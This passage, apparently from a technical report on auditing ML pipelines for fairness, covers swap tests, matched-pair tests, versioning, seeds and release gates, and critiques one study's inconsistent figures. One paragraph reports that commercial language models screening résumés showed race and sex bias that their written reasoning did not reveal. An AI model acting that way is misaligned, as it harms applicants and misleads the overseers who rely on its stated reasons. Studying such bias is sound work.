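| One attribute | Share of positive predictions that are correct | 22.2% | 30.6% |
| Two attributes | Selection rate | 38.9% | 22.2% |
| Two attributes | True positive rate | 22.2% | 27.8% |
| Two attributes | Share of positive predictions that are correct | 5.6% | 51.9% |

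Imputation was more likely to widen the gap in true positive rates between groups such as men and women than to narrow it. For groups defined by two attributes, it was slightly more likely to narrow the gap. These figures show how often the gap changed, not by how much, and with 100 models per setting even a small change can be statistically significant. Replacing outliers (unusually high or low values) with typical values reduced accuracy in nearly half of the settings. For groups defined by a single attribute, it widened the gap in true positive rates in 48.7% of settings and narrowed it in 3.7%. A team that replaces outliers automatically therefore has good reason to test that step first.

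Guha and colleagues also found that the benchmarking software they were extending sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. An auditor can catch some errors of this kind by replacing a step with an exact copy of itself and checking that the gap doesn't change.

In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) went further, testing 15 ways of handling missing values in 29,736 pipelines across seven datasets. They blanked out 30% of each complete dataset in several patterns, some of which left more blanks for disadvantaged groups. With nearly all the methods, the gap in true positive rates between groups was about the same as for a model trained on the complete data. The exception, a method that combines data cleaning with model training, reduced the gap from 0.1 to almost 0 on one income dataset but slightly widened it on two others. Deleting incomplete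 records sometimes narrowed the gap, contrary to what Biswas and Rajan found, but it made predictions worse, especially on small datasets.

Arif Khan and colleagues also checked whether a fair imputation step leads to a fair model. An auditor can test imputation by itself by comparing how accurately it fills in missing values for each group. On a diabetes dataset, four methods each did almost equally well for both groups, but the resulting models had gaps in true positive rates ranging from 0.04 to 0.12. On the German credit data, five methods differed widely in how evenly they treated the groups, but all five resulting models had a gap of about 0.02. Testing only the imputation step would therefore have been a poor guide to the fairness of the final decisions.

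A small gap can also mean that the model predicts poorly. *A Data-Centric Approach to Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi, Abreu and Lorena, 2026) found that one neural-network imputation method produced nearly perfect fairness scores but poor predictions. A model that approves everyone has a DPD and an EOD of 0, so auditors should report accuracy alongside the gap for each swap test.

Retraining for every swap takes a lot of computation. The open-source Python library mlinspect, which dates from around 2021, can do a first check with less. It tracks each group's share of the data after every operation and warns when that share changes too much. If women make up 30% of the bank's records before cleaning and 22% afterwards, the engineers learn which line of code to examine. But a change in the make-up of the data doesn't always affect decisions. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS filtered out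 proportionally more men than women, and Biswas and Rajan found that this step changed the gaps they measured by less than 0.005. They seem to have compared racial groups, however, so the effect on men and women remains unclear.

### Fair parts and an unfair whole

A system can fail a fairness test even if every component passes one. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that classifiers that are fair separately may be unfair when combined.

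Suppose an employer uses two tests, a skills test and a personality test, and invites only people who pass both. Each test passes 50% of group A and 50% of group B, so each has a DPD of 0. In group A, the same people pass both tests. In group B, the results are independent, so passing one says nothing about passing the other. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
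| Pass the skills test | 500 | 500 |
| Pass the personality test | 500 | 500 |
| Pass both | 500 | 250 |
| Pass at least one | 500 | 750 |

The joint pass rates are 50% and 25%, so the DPD is 0.25 and the disparate impact ratio is 0.5. If the employer keeps the same tests but invites anyone who passes at least one, the rates become 50% and 75%, and group A is now worse off.

The pass rates of the separate tests limit the share of a group that passes both, but don't determine it. If the tests pass shares p and q of a group, the share that passes both can be anything from p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) up to the smaller of p and q. With p and q at 50%, it can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. If both groups pass each test at 90%, it must be between 80% and 90% for each group, so the DPD cannot exceed 0.1. The risk of a large disparity is therefore greater when each stage rejects many people.

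The employer could have caught the problem by auditing the personality test on the people who reach it. Among those who pass the skills test, the personality test passes everyone in group A and half of group B. Vendors usually test their products on their own samples, where this disparity would not show up.

A biased step can also make the whole system fairer. The feature selection step in the German credit example favoured women and helped to bring the final gap close to 0, so a rule that every step must be neutral would have rejected it and left women worse off. Biswas and Rajan even suggest that developers choose a later step to cancel the bias of an earlier one. That seems fragile, since retraining either step could upset the balance.

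Components can also pass errors on to each other. Huang, Nourian and Griest (2021), in *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services*, give the example of reject inference, in which a lender estimates how the applicants it turned down would have repaid. If predatory pricing pushed accepted Black borrowers into default, the estimates for rejected Black applicants will be too pessimistic, and the lender will train its next model on them. Component tests help find causes like this, but the final decisions also need to be tested separately.

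### Components from outside suppliers

A bank may buy a credit score or an identity check, and an employer may use a language model to summarise or rank résumés. The buyer usually can't see the training data or retrain the model, but it can still swap in a competitor's product or a simple rule, rerun the pipeline on past cases and compare the gaps between groups. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the result no longer applies, so the buyer has to record which version it tested.

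Language models also allow a more direct check, using the pairs of made-up applications that Kusner and Loftus describe. In this matched-pair test, the two copies of each résumé carry names that suggest different races or sexes. The auditor runs each copy through the system separately, with the same instructions the employer uses in practice. The auditor should use many names for each group, because a single name may also suggest age or social class, and should repeat the runs if the model's answers vary.

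Only the pairs with different outcomes carry information about bias. If b is the number of pairs in which only the first copy gets an interview, and c the number in which only the second does, then

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, b is 60 and c is 40. The interview rates differ by 2 percentage points and z is 2.0, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96. With 1,000 unrelated résumés in each group and interview rates near 50%, the same difference would give a z of only about 0.9, because differences in qualifications that pairing removes would add noise to the comparison.

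*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open models for bias in hiring. Telling a model not to discriminate, which earlier studies had suggested was enough to remove bias, stopped working once the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

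Newer models have replaced the commercial ones in the study, so the size and direction of the bias may be different today. But a supplier could still truthfully report that its model passed a matched-pair test with a short prompt, even if the employer's longer prompt would bring out a bias. Karvonen and Marks reduced the differences to below 2.5% by editing the model's internal calculations, but a customer who can only send text to a commercial model can't do that.

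A matched-pair test measures only whether the name affects the result, not the whole gap between groups. If a model gives no weight to names but scores graduates of expensive universities much higher, the two applications in each pair will get the same result while real selection rates differ widely between groups. The employer still needs to measure the DPD among its actual applicants.

### What modular tests miss

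Swapping steps compares ways of carrying out a task but doesn't test whether the task is the right one. In the health-care case, a team could have tried every method of cleaning data and building features and still ended up with a model that predicted costs. A team can swap the target too, but only if someone questions it and has data on an alternative. Swapping can't test whether the hospital should ration extra care by algorithm at all. Black and colleagues surveyed research on fairness along the pipeline and found that most of it concerned the modelling stage, with little on how teams define the problem or how the stages interact.

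A swap test can miss interactions that appear only in use, because it reruns stored cases, in which applicants and staff can't react to the change. In a live system, loan officers may override the model more often for one group, or applicants may learn to leave certain questions blank. Huang and colleagues add that a hand-set threshold can stop meeting the fairness limit when the model or its incoming data change. Similarly, if the bank makes the income question optional and self-employed applicants start to skip it, an imputation step that was harmless in testing will begin to estimate incomes for people unlike those in its training data. Arif Khan and colleagues built six of their ten test scenarios around such differences between training and use, but a team can simulate only the changes it has thought of.

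## Versioning data, models and audit results

A swap test reruns stored cases, so it works only if the team has kept everything the original result depended on. An auditor checking last year's figures needs the same kind of record, as does a team trying to explain why a gap grew between two releases. Versioning means keeping each state of the data, code, model and audit results under its own identifier, so that people can return to it later.

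### What to save

| Item | What could change unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Data snapshot, including the split into training and test sets | Someone corrects past applications in the source database |
| Labels, and the rule that produced them | A "bad" loan becomes one that is 60 days late, not 90 |
| Group definitions, and where the group labels came from | An analyst merges two small groups |
| Code, settings and library versions | A library update changes a default setting |
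| Random seeds | A rerun shuffles the training data differently |
| The trained model and how it runs in production | Engineers move it to cheaper hardware |
| Decision thresholds | A manager raises the cutoff |
| Metric code | A new toolkit averages two gaps where the old one took the larger |
| Audit output: each person's score and decision, group sizes and results | Only the word "pass" survives |

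A dataset's name is not enough to reproduce a fairness result, because studies can use different versions of the data and define groups differently. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined nine papers that used the same data on a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. Between them, the papers used seven combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and rule for dividing people into groups. The researchers trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.75, but rankings by EOD were almost unrelated, at 0.04. The best and worst models differed in EOD by only about 0.10 on average, so chance may explain some of the changes in ranking.

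The audit output should include more than the final number. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that a clean result may mean that there is no gap, that the test covered the wrong features, or that a group was too small for the test to detect anything. If the team has saved the group sizes, a later reader can at least check whether a group was too small.

### Hashes, registries and lineage

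A content hash is a short string that a program computes from the bytes of a file. In practice, two different files never share a hash, even if they differ only in one applicant's income. The team can therefore compare hashes to check whether two audits used the same data, but it also needs the snapshots to see what changed.

Programmers use Git to version code, but it handles very large files poorly. Data Version Control (DVC) is an open-source tool that stores data and model files under their hashes and keeps a small pointer to each one in Git. One Git commit then identifies both the code and the exact data. MLflow, another open-source tool, logs the settings and results of each training run. It also has a catalogue of model versions, called a model registry, which links each version to the run that produced it, according to MLflow's *Model Registry* documentation. *Data Governance for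 Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes combining DVC and MLflow with a separate monitoring tool as a common pattern in production.

The links between these items make up the lineage. The W3C PROV standard describes lineage in terms of entities (such as files), activities (such as training runs) and agents (people or programs). At the bank, the record might show that audit run 31 generated an audit result using model version 8 and a particular snapshot, and that a named analyst was responsible. Someone who doubts the result can follow the links back to the original applications.

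Ordinary logs can be edited, which is a weakness when the people who run the audit also want the release to go ahead. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies and describes several systems that make tampering detectable. One hashes the data, code, settings and model, combines the hashes into a single string, and writes that string to a shared ledger. If anyone later edits one of the files, the recomputed string no longer matches the one in the ledger. This check can reveal later changes, but it can't show that the original record was correct.

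Lineage can also be traced back only so far. According to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), tools such as MLflow record which dataset a model used but show little about how individual records affected its training.

### Seeds and settings that are easy to miss

Training a neural network involves random choices, and the gap between groups can depend on them. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times on census data to predict income, and the gap in error rates between women and men varied widely. Most of the variation disappeared when they fixed the order of the training data and let the network's starting weights vary, but it was as large as before when they fixed the starting weights and let the order vary. A team that saves only the seed for the starting weights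 will therefore struggle to reproduce the gap. Saving the trained model avoids the problem for audits of that model, but a swap test that involves retraining still needs the seeds.

Mitigation tools can have their own random seeds. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which sets decision thresholds for each group after training. Narla had set the seed on all three underlying models, but results still differed between otherwise identical runs. This happened because ThresholdOptimizer's `predict` function also makes random choices, and its seed was unset. After Narla passed the seed to all 22 `predict` calls, two consecutive full runs on each dataset gave identical results on every metric.

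The tool deliberately chooses at random between two thresholds because a single one often can't give a group exactly the required selection rate. In an example in Fairlearn's user guide, the threshold for women is 0.110 with a probability of about 63% and 0.096 with a probability of about 37%. A woman with a score of 0.100 gets a positive prediction only when the tool picks the lower threshold. The random seed is unset by default, so submitting her case again may produce a different prediction.

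Setting the random seed makes an audit repeatable, but it can stop randomised thresholds from working in live use. If the system handles applicants one at a time and passes the same seed with every call, each applicant gets the same random draw. The tool then always picks the same threshold for a given group, instead of the mixture meant to equalise selection rates. A live system should let the draws vary and store each decision.

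Results can also change even when the model file and all the seeds stay the same. Companies often run large models with less precise arithmetic because it is cheaper. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested how this affects an audit, holding the model, records, threshold and audit code fixed. In one test, a 24-billion-parameter language model classified 20,000 people as employed or not. Moving it to an 8-bit format and a different serving program raised the share classified as employed from 45% to 54%. The DPD between men and women fell from 0.057 to 0.042, which turned a fail into a pass at a limit of 0.05.

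Most of that improvement came from selecting more people. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number, the 8-bit version had a DPD of 0.054, which still failed. Smaller changes in arithmetic had much less effect. On a smaller model, these changes altered at most 41 of 204,204 decisions and no verdicts in the planned, unweighted tests. No configuration changed the outcome of a four-fifths test. A team should therefore routinely record the number format and serving program, and consider finer details mainly when a result is close to the limit.

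A customer may be unable to set a seed for a model that a supplier hosts. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by language-model agents, couldn't set one, so it released the raw outputs. Other people can recompute every metric from those outputs, although they can't collect the same decisions again.

### Tracing a gap that grew

Suppose the demographic parity difference between two groups was 0.04 in the bank's March release and is 0.11 in its June release. The team starts by rerunning the March audit from the saved files. If the result isn't 0.04, something is missing from the record, and any further comparison is unreliable.

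Next it compares the two records. The hashes match for the code, the list of library versions, the group definitions and the metric code, so none of those can be the cause. Four things differ. The audit used newer applicants, the model trained on newer loans, the label rule now counts a loan as bad after 60 days late instead of 90, and the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.75. The team brings in the June versions step by step, retraining where necessary:

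| Taken from the June release | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | DPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 48% | 0.04 |
| Applicants | 52% | 47% | 0.05 |
| Applicants and training loans | 52% | 47% | 0.05 |
| The above and the threshold | 49% | 43% | 0.06 |
| The above and the label rule, but not the threshold | 48% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Everything | 45% | 34% | 0.11 |

The newer data account for only 0.01 of the increase, and a change that small between two sets of applicants could easily be chance. The team should repeat the retraining steps with several seeds. The threshold and the label rule account for the other 0.06, but their shares depend on which one the team adds first. If it adds the threshold first, the threshold contributes 0.01 and the label rule 0.05. If it adds the label rule first, each contributes 0.03. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.02 for the threshold and 0.04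 for the label rule. This average is called a Shapley value, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to divide a change in a model's performance among several shifts in the data.

To help explain the result, the team can then use the saved labels to count the people in each group who fell 60 to 89 days behind, whom the old rule treated as good borrowers. If there are many more of them in group 2, training on the new labels has lowered the model's scores for that group. DPD is calculated without outcomes, so the new rule could affect it only through training. EOD would have been harder to interpret, because relabelling the test cases can change it even if every decision stays the same.

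Few teams seem able to trace problems quickly to changes in their data or configuration. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), one practitioner recalls that it took a few months to notice that a filter had excluded a quarter of the data. Another says their team tracks configuration versions but does not automatically link them to sudden changes in the data. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025) describes a public-sector pipeline where the evidence was scattered across files and time periods, which made it hard to compare versions or investigate past decisions.

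Versioning can make the cause of the gap easier to find, but the gap stays at 0.11 until someone changes the label rule or the threshold. No study appears to have isolated the effect of versioning on disparities. Many of the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic production settings.

### What projects record

Tools for recording experiments are popular. *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* examined 969 projects and found 447 that used the tracking tool Weights & Biases and 400 that used MLflow. Only 23 used Evidently AI and five used Deepchecks, both of which test data and models. But a tracking tool stores a fairness result only if someone calculates and logs it.

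In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) looked for such results in 85 GitHub projects that use libraries for privacy, explainability, fairness or security. Of 5,733 calls to these libraries, 5,120 concerned privacy and only 118, in 14 projects, concerned fairness. The researchers then classified a sample of 340 logging statements, and no category for fairness emerged. Of the 340 statements, 249 recorded no metric, 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance and 15 recorded model weights. The researchers couldn't classify the other 11.

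That absence is less striking given that only 14 of the 85 projects used fairness functions. A sample of 340 logging statements from all 85 would contain few fairness results even if those 14 logged everything. Foalem and colleagues also found a credit-risk project that saved its fairness metrics in a spreadsheet file, which a search for logging statements would miss.

One proposal is that projects log each group's share of the training data, the difference between groups in the share of positive labels, any fairness constraint applied in training, and the resulting group metrics. In an accompanying survey, 21 of 22 practitioners agreed that logging for fairness is vital to auditing. The survey went to 2,735 addresses, so those who replied probably care more about the subject than most. An auditor with only these metrics could follow a gap over time but would still need the snapshot, group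 definitions and thresholds to recalculate it.

### Documentation for people

Data cards and model cards are short documents that describe where a dataset came from, what a model is for and where it performs badly. They give outsiders a starting point for reading the records, but Nirujan and colleagues warn that documents written by hand soon stop matching the system. Generating a card's figures from the saved audit output helps keep it accurate, as do tools that prompt developers to write notes while they work.

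Poor documentation can completely undermine an audit. Simson and colleagues examined 22 publications that used the German credit data and report that 10 claimed to extract applicants' sex from a column that doesn't contain enough information to determine it. Biswas and Rajan's feature selection example compares women and men in the same data, so its figures may not reflect applicants' actual sex.

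### Snapshots and the duty to delete

A snapshot with protected attributes is also a store of sensitive personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data such as health records and religious beliefs, and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. Versioning tools keep old copies by design, so deleting someone's records from the current table leaves them in earlier snapshots. Deleting them from those snapshots changes the hashes and may change the audit results.

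A team can't fully reconcile keeping past audits reproducible with deleting personal data, but it can reduce the conflict. It can keep group labels in a separate table with tighter access and an expiry date, and keep personal data out of any log it can't edit. When it deletes someone's data, it can record the date and the number of people removed from each group, rerun the audit on the remaining data, and store the new result beside the old one. The law partly determines how long the team may or must keep the remaining data.

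The team can also keep counts after deleting the individual records. In the loan example at the start, it would need four counts for each group, covering approvals and rejections among applicants who would repay and among those who would not. Anyone can recalculate the DPD, the EOD and the disparate impact ratio from these counts, but they can't redraw the groups, try another threshold or run a swap test. In a very small group, the counts may still reveal what happened to one person.

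## Blocking a release that fails a fairness test

A release gate can keep an unfair model from going live by automatically halting deployment, which a saved audit result can't do on its own. Fairness gates are harder to get right than gates that catch ordinary bugs, because the gap between groups in a sample of people differs from the true gap, sometimes by more than the largest gap the gate allows.

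### The parts of a gate

Suppose the bank wants to block any loan model whose DPD between women and men is above 0.05. The team writes the rule down in a policy file, which might look like this:

```
metric:          demographic parity difference
groups:          women, men
limit:           0.05
rule:            block unless the gap is shown to be small
smallest group:  2,000 people
audit data:      held-out applications, snapshot 14
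may override:    head of credit risk
```

Some of the systems that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed pass such rules to a policy engine, such as the open-source Open Policy Agent, which applies them automatically to every new version. The file should be under version control, and someone outside the modelling team should have to approve changes to it. Each new model then goes through these steps:

1. Engineers register a newly trained model, which triggers the audit job.
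2. The job runs the model on held-out applications, meaning ones that nobody used to train it or to set its thresholds. It uses the same number format and serving program as the live system, since Zhang and Chu found that changing these can turn a fail into a pass.
3. The job attaches the group labels, calculates the gap and its margin of error, and compares them with the limit.
4. If the model passes, the deployment job starts. If it fails, or if the audit crashes or the group labels are missing, deployment does not start. A gate that treats a missing result as a pass will sooner or later release a model that nobody has tested.
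5. The job logs the result whether the model passed or not, and adds the policy file's identifier to the audit record.
6. The person named in the policy file may override a block, but has to give a written reason and a date on which the override expires.

*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes a stricter design. If the DPD for a language group exceeds the limit, the pipeline blocks the model and opens a ticket that lists the affected group and some example cases. Nobody can override the block, and a reviewer can approve the release only after the model passes a new run. The proposal has no test results to support it.

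One reason to allow overrides is that blocking a new model leaves the current one in use, even if it is less fair. If the live model has a DPD of 0.15 and the new one has 0.08, a limit of 0.05 blocks the new model and keeps the larger gap in place. The team could add a second rule that admits a model if it clearly narrows the gap, or leave such cases to the person who can override the block. That person should not be responsible for meeting the release deadline, and someone should count how often they use the override.

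### Two rules for an uncertain result

For groups of n₁ and n₂ people with selection rates s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between the rates is

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂)

The 95% margin of error for the gap in selection rates is about 1.96 times the gap's standard error. With 500 people in each group and selection rates near 0.5, the standard error is 0.032 and the margin is ±0.06. If the bank measures a gap of 0.04, the true gap could plausibly be anything from −0.02 to 0.10, so the team can't tell from the data whether the model meets a limit of 0.05.

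Many gates ignore this and compare the measured gap directly with the limit. A team that takes the margin into account has to decide what to do when the result is unclear. It can block the model unless the whole range lies within the limit, so that the gap is shown to be small. Or it can block only if the whole range lies outside the limit, so that the gap is shown to be large. The table gives the approximate chance that a model passes under each approach, for a limit of 0.05 and selection rates near 0.5:

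| People in each group | True gap | Compare the measured gap only | Block unless shown to be small | Block only if shown to be large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 52% | 0% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 22% | 0% | 89% |
| 500 | 0 | 89% | 0% | over 99% |
| 500 | 0.10 | 6% | 0% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 0 | over 99% | 77% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | under 1% | under 1% | 11% |

A rule that blocks a model unless its fairness gap is shown to be small can hold back fair models. With 500 people in each group, it blocks every model because the margin of error alone is wider than the permitted gap. If the rule instead blocks a model only when the gap is shown to be large, unfair models can be released. With 100 people in each group, a model with twice the permitted gap would be released 89% of the time.

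Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, call these approaches the pessimist's and the optimist's. Their versions test whether a model performs well enough for every group, not whether it performs equally well for all of them. Suppose the bank requires at least 70% accuracy for each group and has data on 20 people from one group. Under their formulas, the optimist accepts the model if it is correct for at least 11 of the 20, while the pessimist requires at least 17.

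The optimist's rule can reward a team for not collecting data, since a small sample rarely proves that a model is unfair. Researchers looked for this effect by training models on growing shares of 18 public datasets. Scores under the rule mostly rose as the data grew, apparently because the models improved, so the experiment did not show the bad incentive. But the added data was also used for training. A team that enlarges only its audit sample does not improve its model and is more likely to have its release blocked.

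Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) suggest in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that the choice depends on who is testing. An outside auditor who wants to accuse a company has to show that the gap is large, while a company that wants to say its model is fair may prefer to show that the gap is small. This supports blocking a release unless the gap is shown to be small, at least where a wrong decision does serious harm and the bank can gather enough data.

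Adding a third outcome besides pass and fail can make the strict rule easier to accept. *AgentAssay* (2026), which covers tests for AI agents, defines a gate that deploys on a pass, blocks on a fail and sends inconclusive results to a person. For a fairness test, that person should usually first ask whether the team can get more data.

### How many people a gate needs

For a 95% margin of ±0.05 with selection rates near 0.5, a team needs about 770 people in each group:

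n = 0.5 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 770

Even that is too few people for the strict rule, because with a margin of 0.05 only a measured gap of exactly 0 would pass. The team needs about 2,100 people in each group for a model with no true gap to pass 80% of the time.

Singh and colleagues give a formula for the opposite task of showing that a gap exceeds the limit. For two groups of equal size it becomes

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ (true gap − limit)²

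The 1.96 sets the chance of wrongly calling a model unfair, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an unfair model. For DPD, σ² is s(1 − s), where s is the selection rate, so σ² is 0.25 when s is 0.5. Detecting a true gap of 0.10 against a limit of 0.05 then takes about 1,570 people in each group. If the true gap is 0.07, the number rises to about 9,800.

Testing a gap in error rates takes more people than testing DPD, because each error rate is calculated from only some of the people in a group. For the true positive rate (TPR), σ² is TPR × (1 − TPR) divided by the group's base rate, so a group in which a quarter of people are positive needs four times as many people as one in which everybody is. In Singh and colleagues' example using US income data, testing the TPR gap took about 1.6 times as many people as testing DPD. Because DPD needs no outcomes, a bank can easily enlarge a DPD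 test by running the new model on past applications, including ones it turned down.

Small companies, and small groups at large companies, may never reach these sample sizes. A few dozen people are too few to check a limit of 0.05 reliably. In these cases, a company can pool data over time or set a looser limit, and can leave the decision to a person who knows how weak the evidence is.

### A gate for heart-disease models

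Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a working gate for models that predict whether a patient has heart disease, and published detailed results in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*. Their pipeline uses GitHub Actions to run the checks and MLflow to store models and audit results. If a model's DPD or EOD between women and men exceeds 0.05 on the validation data, the pipeline blocks the model and triggers retraining.

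The study used three datasets: the main one of 303 patients from Cleveland, Statlog Heart with 270 patients, and 70,000 records from Kaggle. The data was split into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same mix of sex and diagnosis in each part.

On the Cleveland data, the first model had a DPD of 0.31, far above the limit. The researchers then reweighted the training data. Each patient's weight was 1 divided by their sex's share of the patients with the same diagnosis. Of the 139 Cleveland patients with heart disease, 25 were women, so a woman with the disease got a weight of about 5.6 and a man with the disease about 1.2. After weighting, women and men counted equally within each diagnosis, so the model learned from data in which heart disease appeared equally common in both sexes.

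| Model and data | Accuracy | DPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, Cleveland, before reweighting | 88% | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| XGBoost, Cleveland, after reweighting | 86% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression, Cleveland | 82% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Random forest, Kaggle | 71.2% | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| XGBoost, Kaggle | 73.5% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Logistic regression, Kaggle | 62.7% | 0.011 | 0.034 |

The fairness audit took 41 seconds per run, which Hossain and colleagues put at less than 5% of typical training time, so computing time is not a good reason to go without a gate. They conclude that automated gates can work in production and that fairness improved with little loss of accuracy.

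Only the Cleveland data can support the second conclusion. The Kaggle models passed without any mitigation, so there was nothing to fix. For Statlog, the paper reports accuracy and similar measures but no gaps between groups. Statlog isn't an independent check either, since *A systematic review of machine learning in heart disease prediction* describes it as derived from the Cleveland data. The experiment also has no comparison with a team working without a gate. Reweighting narrowed the gap, but Hossain and colleagues could have applied it without a gate.

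### The size of the validation set

A 20% share of 303 patients is about 61 people, of whom about 20 are women. With positive rates near 0.5, the standard error of the DPD is

√(0.25/41 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.14

The measured demographic parity difference (DPD) of 0.04 has a 95% margin of roughly ±0.27. Under the strict rule, the gate would have blocked the reweighted model too. The gate in the study compares only the measured gap with the limit, and with 61 people the result depends largely on chance. A model with truly equal positive rates would pass about 29% of the time, compared with about 22% for a model with a true gap of 0.10 and about 10% for one with a true gap of 0.20.

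The EOD is calculated from even fewer people. Only about five of the 20 women would have heart disease, so one more missed diagnosis would lower the women's true positive rate by 0.2, four times the limit. The drop in accuracy from 88% to 86% means about one more patient was misclassified. Hossain and colleagues report that this drop is not statistically significant, but with so few patients, a much larger drop might not be either.

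The Kaggle results are far more reliable in this respect. Twenty percent of that data is 14,000 people, and if each sex makes up at least a third of them, the standard error of the DPD is about 0.01 or less. The measured gaps of 0.011 to 0.021 are then clearly below the limit.

### Whether the reported figures fit together

The Cleveland results have a second problem, which adding more patients would not solve. The argument below is an inference from the published figures and the public data, not a finding by Hossain and colleagues or from a published replication.

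It depends on how common heart disease was in each sex. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, records the diagnosis as a number from 0 to 4, where 0 means no disease. The GitHub user davidhintelmann (2020), in *Heart-Disease*, dropped six patients with missing values and found disease in 55.72% of the remaining 201 men and 26.04% of the remaining 96 women. The notebook also lists the six dropped patients. Adding them back gives these base rates:

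- Men: 114 of 206, or 0.553
- Women: 25 of 97, or 0.258
- Everyone: 139 of 303, or 0.459

The base rates differ by 0.296. Hossain and colleagues kept the mix of sex and diagnosis the same in every part of the data, so the validation set must have nearly the same rates.

Take the first model, with its EOD of 0. Women and men then have the same TPR and the same FPR, and the formula from the beginning applies:

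DPD = (TPR − FPR) × 0.296

TPR − FPR can't be more than 1, and it equals 1 only if the model makes no mistakes. Even then, the DPD would be about 0.30. The paper's more exact DPD for the first model is 0.312. If the validation set has disease in 23 of 41 men and 5 of 20 women, which is one natural way to round the split, the diagnosis rates for men and women differ by 0.311. But the first model is only 88% accurate, so with an EOD of 0, its DPD should be between 0.22 and 0.24.

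Hossain and colleagues write that they ran the fairness audit "before model training", when there were no predictions to audit. The audit code most likely compared the diagnoses with themselves, which would give an EOD of exactly 0 and a DPD equal to the difference in disease rates. The starting figure of 0.31 would then reflect differences among the patients rather than bias in a model.

The figures after reweighting don't fit together either. Write T and F for the true and false positive rates among all patients. A model with 86% accuracy is wrong about 14% of them:

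0.459 × (1 − T) + 0.541 × F = 0.14

Replacing 0.541 with the smaller number 0.459 can only make the left side smaller, so

0.459 × (1 − T + F) ≤ 0.14, which gives T − F ≥ 0.695

If both sexes had exactly these rates, the DPD would be at least 0.695 × 0.296 ≈ 0.206. An EOD of 0.03 allows the rates to differ between the sexes by up to 0.03. Each sex's positive rate is a weighted average of its TPR and FPR, so these differences can reduce the DPD by at most 0.03:

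DPD ≥ 0.206 − 0.03 ≈ 0.18

The reported DPD is 0.04. For the logistic regression, with 82% accuracy and an EOD of 0.02, the same steps give a DPD of at least 0.16, but the reported value is 0.03. Rounding can't explain differences this large. The accuracy and the gaps may come from different models, thresholds or parts of the data, and the saved predictions would show whether they do. The tables contain other signs of a mix-up. One gives the accuracy after reweighting as 88% and another as 86%, and a note under the first table describes a random forest, although that table's rows are labelled XGBoost and logistic regression.

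The algebra also shows that the two limits conflict on this data. A perfect model would have an EOD of 0 and a DPD of about 0.30, so the gate would block it. A model whose true DPD and true EOD are both 0.05 or less could be at most about 69% accurate on patients like these. A team that copies the gate for a diagnostic model should therefore probably drop the DPD limit and keep the one on error rates. It is worth calculating a perfect model's scores before switching on any gate.

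The claims about live use are weak as well. The abstract says the DPD stayed at or below 0.05 in production, but the results section gives a production DPD of 0.07, above the paper's own limit, over three monitoring cycles with no alert. The 30 days of monitoring for changes in the data were simulated.

Gates may still be a good idea, but the fall from 0.31 to 0.04 is not evidence that a gate reduced a disparity. The study shows that a team can connect a fairness check to ordinary deployment tools and that the check runs quickly.

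### Repeated tries

A blocked team will usually change something and try again. That is the purpose of a gate, but each try is also another chance to pass by luck. On a validation set like the Cleveland one, a model with truly equal positive rates passes 29% of the time. In five independent tries, each with a fresh random split, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.71⁵ ≈ 82%

For a model with a true gap of 0.10, five tries at the fairness test raise the chance of a pass from 22% to about 71%. This can happen without any intent to cheat. Ganesh and colleagues found that changing the order of the training data can shift the gap between groups, so an engineer who reruns a failed job "to see if it was a fluke" gives the model another chance to pass by luck. Larger samples greatly reduce this risk. With 2,000 people in each group, the same model has less than a 1% chance of passing even after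 five tries.

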